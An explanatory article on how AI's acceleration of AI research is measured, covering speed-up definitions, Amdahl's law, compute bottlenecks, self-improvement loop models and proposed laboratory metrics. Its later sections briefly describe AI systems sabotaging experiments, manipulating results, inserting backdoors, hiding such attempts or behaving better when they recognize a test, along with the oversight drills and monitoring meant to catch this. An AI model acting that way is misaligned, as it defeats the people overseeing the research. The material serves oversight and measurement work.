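# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research: the metrics and the record of forecasts based on them

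## What acceleration of AI research means and why laboratories measure it

AI laboratories, the companies that develop large AI models, now use their own models to help build the next ones. The work of building models is called AI research and development (AI R&D), and it includes coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and analyzing the results. Acceleration means that using AI speeds up this work and the progress that follows from it. Several laboratories and outside groups have tried to measure the speedup.

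The numbers differ widely, even within one company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has three for 2026. Its typical engineer adds about eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Staff who use its most capable internal model estimate that they are about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Its models' scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, cites the last two figures from a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

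All three figures can be right, because they measure different things against different baselines. The code figure compares the amount of code with the amount two years earlier. The productivity figure compares the present with an alternative that staff have to imagine. The benchmark figure compares this year's slope with an earlier slope. Anthropic's staff already had chatbots in that earlier period and, from February 2025, a coding agent, so the 1.9 is not a comparison with a laboratory that has no AI.

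### How laboratories make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its core is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model by running data through the network on thousands of chips and adjusting the numbers until the output improves. Much of the human work is finding the best way to do this.

Suppose a researcher suspects that filtering the training data differently would make the model better at mathematics. She first has to choose this idea over a dozen others to test. She writes the code for the filter and the test, then runs it on a small model because a full-sized run would cost too much. She reads the results and judges whether the gain is real or a fluke. Changes that pass this check go into the full training run, which staff monitor for crashes and other signs of failure. Tests of the finished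 model then suggest what to try next.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes the coding and the data), running them, and analysing results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, divides it by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, set priorities and interpret surprises, while research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. Toner and colleagues also warn that there is little data on what AI R&D consists of day to day. Anyone who claims that AI does a quarter of the work needs to know what all of that work is.

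AI researchers first used AI tools for coding. According to Anthropic, its staff at first wrote code and documents by hand, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they had agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, which could edit whole files. Today's agents also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents.

AI's contribution to the other stages of research is more uneven. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Toner and colleagues report that models now filter training data and grade solutions at massive scale. One laboratory employee at their workshop described using AI to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. There is little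 evidence beyond anecdotes about monitoring training runs. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. The company estimates that this would normally take two to three days of work. AI also helps researchers analyze results, both with charts and by spotting patterns across runs. It remains weakest at choosing what to work on, where Anthropic itself reports that Claude is still far behind people.

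### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a team of researchers at a laboratory began using AI tools at the start of this year. The figures for this hypothetical team are invented but consistent with one another.

*Task speed-up* is how many times faster one kind of task goes with AI than without it. If coding an experiment takes a team eight hours without AI and two hours with it, the task speed-up for coding is 4.

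*Researcher uplift* is how many times more effective research work a person produces with AI than without it. Suppose AI speeds up coding, which took half of a researcher's time, while the other half of the work goes at the old pace. If the researcher now finishes eight useful experiments in the time that five would have taken, the uplift is 1.6.

The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI progresses than it would if researchers had no AI help. For example, a team with AI help may still have to wait for the same chips to run its experiments. If its models improve as much in ten months as they would have in twelve without that help, the multiplier is 1.2.

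*AI-attributable acceleration* is the part of an observed rise in the rate of progress that comes from using AI rather than from more compute (processing power), staff or data. For example, a team's models might gain 10 points on a capability index one year and 15 the next. If extra chips alone would have brought the second year's gain to 12.5, AI accounts for the remaining 2.5 points, or half of the five-point rise.

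*Automation share* is the fraction of research work that AI does or leads. For example, if coding used to be half of a team's work and AI now does all the coding, the share is 50 percent.

The team could therefore truthfully announce that AI makes it four times as fast, that its models improve one and a half times as quickly as last year, or that AI has sped up its progress by a fifth. Unlike these figures, automation share does not measure speed. If an agent takes over half the coding but works no faster than the people it replaces, the share rises and the pace stays the same. An assistant that leads none of the work can still save everyone hours. METR found that people at Anthropic remain in control and that much of the acceleration there comes from using models as research assistants.

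Anthropic's three figures measure different things. The twelvefold figure is the staff's estimate of researcher uplift. The 1.9 figure is an observed rise in the rate of progress, but it doesn't show how much of that rise is AI-attributable. The eightfold figure fits none of the five terms because it counts code regardless of its value, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company's safety policy makes a similar distinction, stating that a doubling of progress "is not the same idea" as a doubling of researchers' productivity (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

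Measuring acceleration also requires a unit of progress, and the choice of unit can change the result. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate narrow from broad capabilities, since AI systems might get better at optimising AI R&D benchmarks without getting better at other economically valuable work. A laboratory with such systems would have a high multiplier on its own tests and a low one elsewhere. METR's finding about Anthropic is limited in a similar way. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it concerns the sorts of task that are easy to measure.

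### The comparison nobody can make

All of these definitions except automation share compare research done with AI to how the same research would have gone without it, which nobody can observe. Anthropic had its models in October 2026, for example, so nobody could see what the same people with the same chips would have done that month without AI. Statisticians call this unobserved case the counterfactual, and every method of measuring acceleration is a way of estimating it.

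Comparing current progress with past progress doesn't isolate the effect of AI tools, because other things have changed too. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. New training methods like these can speed up progress even if researchers use no AI. In 2024 Anthropic's engineers got AI help by copying text to and from a chatbot, so the tools probably don't explain most of the increase.

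A similar question came up over Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that scored well above the earlier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as calling the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic did not share the details. Even if the statement is accurate, it is hard to turn into a number. If a researcher has an idea and an agent lets her test it in a day instead of a week, the idea is human, but the model might have come months later without the agent.

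It is also possible to overlook AI's contribution because progress is steady. If each gain is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without AI, and AI's help could do no more than keep the pace constant. Anthropic has made a similar claim. According to Zinner, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it was fairly confident the 2025 speed-up had other causes, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

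The same problem affects measurements of single tasks. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to it for that long, and the company says work of this sort wouldn't have happened without AI. Its gain is therefore the value of the fixes, which may be much less than the value of four years of an engineer's time.

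"Without AI" can also mean either suddenly losing the tools or never having had them. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months. If the company switched the tools off tomorrow, that person would probably be slow for a while, perhaps slower than before the tools existed. A laboratory that had never had them would have kept its people in practice, and might have spent the money on more engineers. AI therefore looks more valuable when compared with suddenly losing it than with never having had it. A survey that only asks staff how they would do without AI leaves them to choose the comparison.

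### Who wants the numbers

Laboratories want these measurements partly because their own safety rules refer to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets an acceleration threshold at the level where AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, and the company has tied plans for tighter security and closer monitoring to it. Timing matters as much as accuracy because, as Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark trend steepens, the research that steepened it is already over. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, asked for evidence that would give earlier warning, and objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration well before AI could do all the research alone. Companies can also use the measurements for everyday decisions. Chan and colleagues note that a company may need to know whether its human reviewers are keeping up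 with AI-generated work, and whether to put more into safety research.

Governments worry that AI research could move too fast for the people responsible for it to keep up. Toner and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. People could understand and control less of the research process, and they could have less time to react to what it produces. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, and each successor does the same. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway version of this is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for. A government that knew the pace of research could decide what companies must report, or whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D.

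At present the public mostly knows what the companies choose to publish. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders and policy makers have trouble telling how fast AI research goes because most of it happens inside the frontier laboratories. He also defended keeping the causes of the speed-up secret, because they are commercially sensitive and publishing them could help others go faster. That is a real drawback of openness, but secrecy leaves the public with conclusions it can't check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

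Forecasters need these measurements to judge how strongly better AI feeds back into better research. If that feedback is strong enough, some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains. Cunningham and colleagues have proposed a list of quantities that companies could measure and feasibly share. More data may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works. Some observers see a coding agent as the start of a feedback loop, while others see the same agent as another software tool, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

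Each kind of evidence deals differently with the missing case, which is the same research done without AI. Theoretical work derives it from assumptions about how research works. Controlled experiments create it on a small scale by randomly withholding AI from some tasks. Surveys ask staff to imagine it. Counts of code and indices built from work records track what people and machines do over time, but they include no AI-free case unless an earlier period is used as one. Analyses of capability trends compare the current rate of improvement with an earlier rate. An outside assessor with inside access, as METR had at Anthropic, can combine several of these methods. Anyone can check forecasts based on any of them once the forecast date has passed.

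## How faster tasks turn into faster research

The hypothetical team in the previous section coded four times as fast with AI, but its researchers got only 1.6 times as much done, and its models improved only 1.2 times as fast. Economists have fairly simple formulas for both steps where the gain shrank, but the numbers that go into them are uncertain enough to change the result.

### Amdahl's law

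Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them coding. If AI makes her ten times faster at coding, that work takes 1.6 hours. Her other work still takes 24 hours, so she finishes a week's work in 25.6 hours, which makes her 40/25.6 = 1.56 times faster overall.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in the 1960s that extra processors help little when part of a calculation can't be split up. If one task takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

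1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. For the researcher that is 1/(0.6 + 0.04). Even if coding took no time at all, she would still have 24 hours of other work, so she can never become more than 1/0.6 = 1.67 times faster. Most of the possible gain has already arrived by the time coding is ten times faster. Going from ten times to a hundred times would add only another 6 percent.

### When coding becomes cheap

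Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same work in the same proportions, but people rarely do that when one task becomes ten times faster. She might test five versions of a data filter instead of spending a day working out which one to test. She would then be replacing some of the thinking with coding, and her overall speedup would be greater than 1.56. Since she could always have kept to the old mix of work, 1.56 is the minimum speedup if she chooses sensibly.

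The gain is just as easy to overstate. As with Claude's 800 software fixes at Anthropic, some of the extra jobs she takes on may be worth far less than the hours they would have taken by hand. The economist Tom Cunningham calls such jobs Cadillac tasks, according to Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported that AI sped up their work by a median factor of 3 but raised its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected the speed-up to be larger than the gain in value, and Cadillac tasks are one reason it would be.

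Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how far people shift towards an activity when it becomes faster. If coding becomes 1 percent faster relative to other work, the elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of code to other work rises. At an elasticity of 0, the ratio never changes, which is Amdahl's case of fixed proportions. At 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the researcher still spends 40 percent of her time on coding and gets ten times as much code. Above 1, she spends more of her time on coding because it can easily replace her other work.

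One formula, which Kwa also uses, covers all these cases. With σ for the elasticity, researcher uplift is

[f × s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1)),

and at σ = 1 this becomes s^f. It assumes that she divides her time in the most productive way. For the same researcher and the same tenfold speed-up in coding, it gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Researcher uplift | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Uplift if coding took no time |
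|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.56 | 6% | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 17% | 2.78 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.51 | 40% | no limit |
| 2 (easy substitution) | 4.60 | 87% | no limit |

The uplift almost triples from the top row to the bottom, although AI is equally good at coding in every row. In the bottom row she produces about 22 times as much code as before and does a fifth as much reading, planning and interpreting. That might suit someone who tunes settings by brute force, but it would be odd for research in general, because a researcher can't explain a surprising result just by writing more code. An elasticity of 1 or less seems more plausible. Kwa infers from the volume of code at Anthropic that the elasticity there is at least 0.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modeling.

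### Compute as the second input

How much researcher uplift speeds up AI progress also depends on compute. The simplest model is another Cobb-Douglas function, with researchers' labor and compute as the inputs. If the inputs have equal weight and the laboratory's stock of chips doesn't change, the progress multiplier is the square root of the researcher uplift, so a 4-fold uplift doubles the rate of progress.

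Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Kwa cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, under which progress doubles at an uplift of about 3.5. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's weight at about two-thirds. They reason that a company that spends its research money efficiently should divide it according to how much each input contributes, and they guess that 59 to 75 percent goes to compute. If labor's weight is one-third, a 4-fold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6, and doubling progress takes an 8-fold uplift. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is roughly a doubling, so the choice of weights could determine whether a given uplift crosses it.

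Some estimates of the overall effect are much lower than the speed-ups engineers report. The post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but AI progress by a factor of only around 1.15. Those are one observer's guesses, but the gap between them is about what the formulas predict.

Cobb-Douglas may also overstate the speedup, because it implies that enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. Skeptics argue that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, so beyond some point more ideas don't help without the compute to test them. In the formula, this means an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute below 1, which caps progress for any fixed stock of chips.

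Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the maximum speedup, again with equal weights. Economists have estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity, even an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers could make progress only about 6 times faster. At an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum would be 2 times faster.

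The ceiling has little effect at moderate uplifts. With the manufacturing elasticity, a 4-fold uplift gives a multiplier of 1.8 instead of 2, but a 100-fold uplift gives 3.9 instead of 10. People who disagree about compute bottlenecks can therefore agree about how much AI speeds up research today and still expect very different speedups once AI does most of the work.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in manufacturing. A laboratory with abundant AI labor could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, and more efficient algorithms would let it run more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number. Forethought responds that training runs have grown much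 faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments fell over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. That is a good argument against a very strict bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out a milder one, because the number of researchers also grew over that decade and may have compensated for the decline in experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how laboratories responded as chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. If laboratories respond by buying far more computing per employee, compute and labor are easy to substitute. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company and year, 27 in all. Their first analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no hard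 bottleneck. Their second allows for the fact that experiments need more compute as the leading models grow. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from 0, the strictest possible bottleneck.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, then applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the second version most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. That would put research compute at nine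 times training compute rather than a third of it, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

### Diminishing returns and the self-sustaining loop

The calculation so far covers only how much AI speeds up research at one moment. The larger question is whether faster research improves AI quickly enough to speed up the next round of research too. Diminishing returns make this harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. For instance, a laboratory can remove duplicated text from its training data only once.

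AI agents may run into the same problem sooner than people do. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can only reach a certain height, it clears the low branches quickly and then has nothing left to pick. A burst of improvements found by AI would then be weak evidence of the pace a year later, unless the next model can find improvements that the current one can't.

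Suppose AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. An improvement that halves the computing a model needs would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next improvement is harder to find. In the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones developed for whole economies, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to

R^λ / A^β.

Here R is research effort, λ is lower when people working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and β is higher when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the *return to research*. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and the loop sustains itself if this ratio is above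 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With a return of 2, AI improving itself produces an explosion, in which the next doublings take 8.5 months and then 6, and keep getting shorter until something outside the model stops this. AI also improves itself at the two lower returns, but without an explosion. With a return of exactly 1, each doubling takes another 12 months. With a return of one-half, the next doublings take 24 months and then 48.

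Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. The higher figure comes from Ho and Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. They point out that this count misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision research.

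These estimates leave out compute, treating research as if it needed only researchers. If labor has a weight of one-third, the return to adding AI researchers alone is a third as large, and Ho and Whitfill find that this pushes all their estimates below 1. If compute is a stricter bottleneck than Cobb-Douglas assumes, the loop would eventually stall at any plausible return. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about the strength of the loop and argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

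### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this for AI as it is, with people still doing much of the research. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled
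- the response of capability to efficiency, which they set at 6.5, meaning that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability score
- the response of research effort to capability, or how much more research a laboratory gets done for each extra ECI point, for which they had almost no evidence

They therefore worked backwards to find how large the last number would have to be. With a return of 1, research effort has to double to produce the next doubling of efficiency. Spread over 4.5 ECI points, that doubling is about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on these numbers Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

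Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a 4-fold uplift, and a 4-fold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

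The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. It rests on staff's estimates of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It also treats researchers' labor as the only input to research. If compute has equal weight, the 4-fold uplift becomes a 2-fold gain, or about 4 percent per point.

An average can still hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If uplift had reached only 2-fold after the first 12 points, each of the last 4 would have added 19 percent, which is over the threshold. Later survey answers are also higher. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated a 12-fold uplift for October 2026, which would come to 17 percent per point over the same 16 points. But that model is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the gain per point smaller, and the estimate has the same weaknesses as the earlier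 one.

The threshold could also be lower or higher. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which software efficiency improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to around 7 percent, below their estimate of the gain. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. That would lower the return and raise the threshold.

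"Not yet" is a reasonable reading of these numbers, but changing one input can reverse it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Tadepalli takes a different approach and gets a result close to the threshold. He separates two kinds of improvement: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. The loop needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any AI labor.

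Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both returns must be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and the loop sustained itself in 49 percent of the runs. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments and training, so a shortage of compute could stop the loop even in runs where both returns are above 1.

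His more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, more than knowing all the other inputs together would. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

### What a laboratory would have to record

To apply these formulas to itself, a laboratory would need to know how its researchers divided their time before they had AI and how they divide it now. The researcher in the example now spends 6 percent of her time coding, if she still does the same mix of work. Putting that 6 percent into Amdahl's formula would suggest that AI had made her only 1.06 times faster, when the true figure is 1.56. Knowing both the old and the current time shares would also help estimate the elasticity, since each row of the table implies a different share of time spent coding. Kwa suggests using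 Anthropic's time shares in this way.

The laboratory would also have to break down its compute into experiments, final training runs and the AI agents that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute laboratories use for these agents. OpenAI's 100-fold increase doesn't answer the question, because it gives no starting point. The agents' share of research compute must have begun at 1 percent or less, but it could now be almost all of it or still a tiny part. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how far labor can replace compute by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

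Finally, the slowest step changes as AI improves, so someone has to keep track of it. With coding down to 1.6 hours a week, doubling its speed again would save the researcher 48 minutes, while cutting a tenth from the rest of her work would save almost two and a half hours. If she spends much of that time waiting for chips or for a colleague to review her code, a faster coding agent won't shorten the wait and may lengthen it.

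## Proposed metrics for laboratories to record

Chan and colleagues want laboratories to record fourteen metrics, including the time shares and compute budgets that the formulas need. Only five of the metrics relate to the rate of AI progress, and four are purely about oversight, meaning how well people understand the research and can correct it. Chan and colleagues are concerned about the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen this gap by writing code faster than people can review it, or narrow it by doing some of the reviewing.

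The metrics fall into four groups: tests of models, surveys of staff, monitoring of daily work, and records of a company's staff, spending and rules.

| Group | Metric | What it counts | Who could collect it | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI research benchmarks | Models' scores on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | Companies, outside testers | Tests leave out the vague goals and long projects of real research |
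| Experimental | Comparison with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Companies, outside researchers | Participants' skills vary, so results from different years are hard to compare |
| Experimental | Oversight drills | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's monitoring catches | Companies | A model acting on instructions may behave unlike one that misbehaves unprompted |
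| Experimental | Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests | Companies, outside testers | Models may recognize the test and behave better |
| Experimental | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Companies, outsiders using public data | Gains from larger training runs can look like gains from AI's help |
| Survey-based | Staff views | Reported AI use and productivity gains, by type of task | Companies, outside contractors | Staff misjudge their own gains |
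| Survey-based | AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Companies, reporting privately to governments | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Operational | Researchers' time | Share of working time on each activity | Companies, with software from outsiders | Time use also changes with company priorities |
| Operational | Defects in AI's work | Share of AI-made code and analyses with faults, by level of review | Companies | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI's |
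| Operational | Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research work | Companies, reporting privately to governments | Models may hide their attempts |
| Organizational | Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and output of researchers | Companies, outsiders using public profiles | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
| Organizational | Use of compute | Compute for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Companies, outsiders making rough estimates | Companies may classify the same work differently |
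| Organizational | Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of research spending | Companies, reporting privately to governments | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| Organizational | AI permissions | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each needs | Companies | Approval may be a formality |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

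### How researchers spend their time

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen. Chan and colleagues suggest eight categories for ordinary research work, including coding, analysis and meetings, and three for work with AI: instructing it, reviewing its output and fixing its mistakes. The company would then track the average share of time spent in each category.

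A shift from ordinary work to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation, but weaker evidence of acceleration. Suppose the researcher who used to code for 16 hours of a 40-hour week now codes for 2 hours and spends the other 14 instructing agents and checking their work. Her research probably speeds up if this gives her three times as much useful code, but she gains nothing if she spends the 14 hours repairing bad code and ends up with the same amount as before. The time record could look the same in both cases, so the company would also have to track how many experiments she finishes.

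Time use can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a team that has just finished building its software will code less while it runs experiments. The tracker misses thinking that researchers do away from the screen, and many researchers may object to being monitored.

### The capital share of research spending

The capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to compute. A laboratory that spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on salaries and everything else has a capital share of 60 percent. If it then spends another $600 million on compute for research agents and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 75 percent. Chan and colleagues expect the share to rise like this as AI takes over work that people used to do.

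The share would also reach 75 percent if the laboratory spent the extra money on one larger training run, or if the price of compute doubled and the laboratory bought the same amount. Data on how the compute was used would show whether the agents were using a larger fraction of it, but not whether they had made research faster.

The capital share can also stay flat during a real acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that people may become more valuable while AI does most of the work around them, so a company might hire more researchers. If the laboratory in the example also doubled its other spending to $800 million, the share would return to 60 percent despite the new agents.

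The capital share is ambiguous, but it is one of the easiest metrics to calculate because companies already record the underlying costs for budgets and taxes. Standard tax definitions of research and development could make the figures easier to compare.

### When AI undermines the research

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine the research it is working on. The system might sabotage an experiment, manipulate test results or insert a backdoor, a hidden way into software. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do, which task it was working on, how much autonomy it had, how staff found out, and how much harm it did or could have done. Staff would also judge whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions.

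This metric mainly indicates how much oversight is needed, and is at best indirect evidence of acceleration. Suppose incidents rise from 10 to 30 a month while agent actions rise from one million to three million. The rate per action is the same, so the most likely explanation is that the laboratory is using three times as much AI. If the number of actions had stayed at one million, the models might be behaving worse, the monitoring might have improved, or staff might have started counting cases they used to dismiss as errors.

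A fall in recorded incidents is also hard to interpret, because more capable models may be better at hiding what they do. Oversight drills, in which a company tells a model to attempt sabotage and checks whether its monitors catch it, can help the company estimate how many incidents it misses. If the monitors catch only half of the attempts, the true number of incidents is probably well above the recorded number.

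### Indicators from the expert workshop

Toner and colleagues list three kinds of indicators. The first covers broad abilities that highly automated research would need: completing tasks that take people months, handling messy tasks with unclear goals, and learning new facts and skills on the job.

The second consists of benchmarks for AI research itself, which they arrange as a ladder from engineering through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas to setting strategy. When their report came out in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Anthropic has since tested a small part of what those rungs cover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November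 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. However, choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a research program.

The third kind is evidence from inside companies, such as spending, hiring and the size of the tasks that staff hand to AI. Much of this overlaps with the fourteen metrics, but Toner and colleagues add the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. A company that gains a lot from automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. It might also delay a release because of safety problems or a shortage of chips, so the company would need to explain the gap.

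Toner and colleagues mark only three indicators as both especially valuable and especially feasible: the length of tasks that AI can complete, direct measures of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. The impressions are easy to collect but hard to trust, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

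People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can also interpret the same indicator in opposite ways. At the time of the workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and expect a quick fix. A rise in the share of automated tasks could likewise mean that AI will soon help automate the rest, or that it has done the tasks that are easiest to define and check and progress is about to stall.

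METR had a similar problem at Anthropic even with inside access. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. The workshop's participants still thought the data worth collecting. One indicator that could distinguish between their differing views is whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, people may remain central to research even as it speeds up. It would help if both sides of this disagreement said in advance which results would change their minds.

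### A standard list of research tasks

Companies that report how much of their research AI does may define a task differently. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a shared list of tasks. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks in each. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect, but it is too coarse for AI research. Its closest occupation is computer and information research scientist, and the first task listed there, analyzing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

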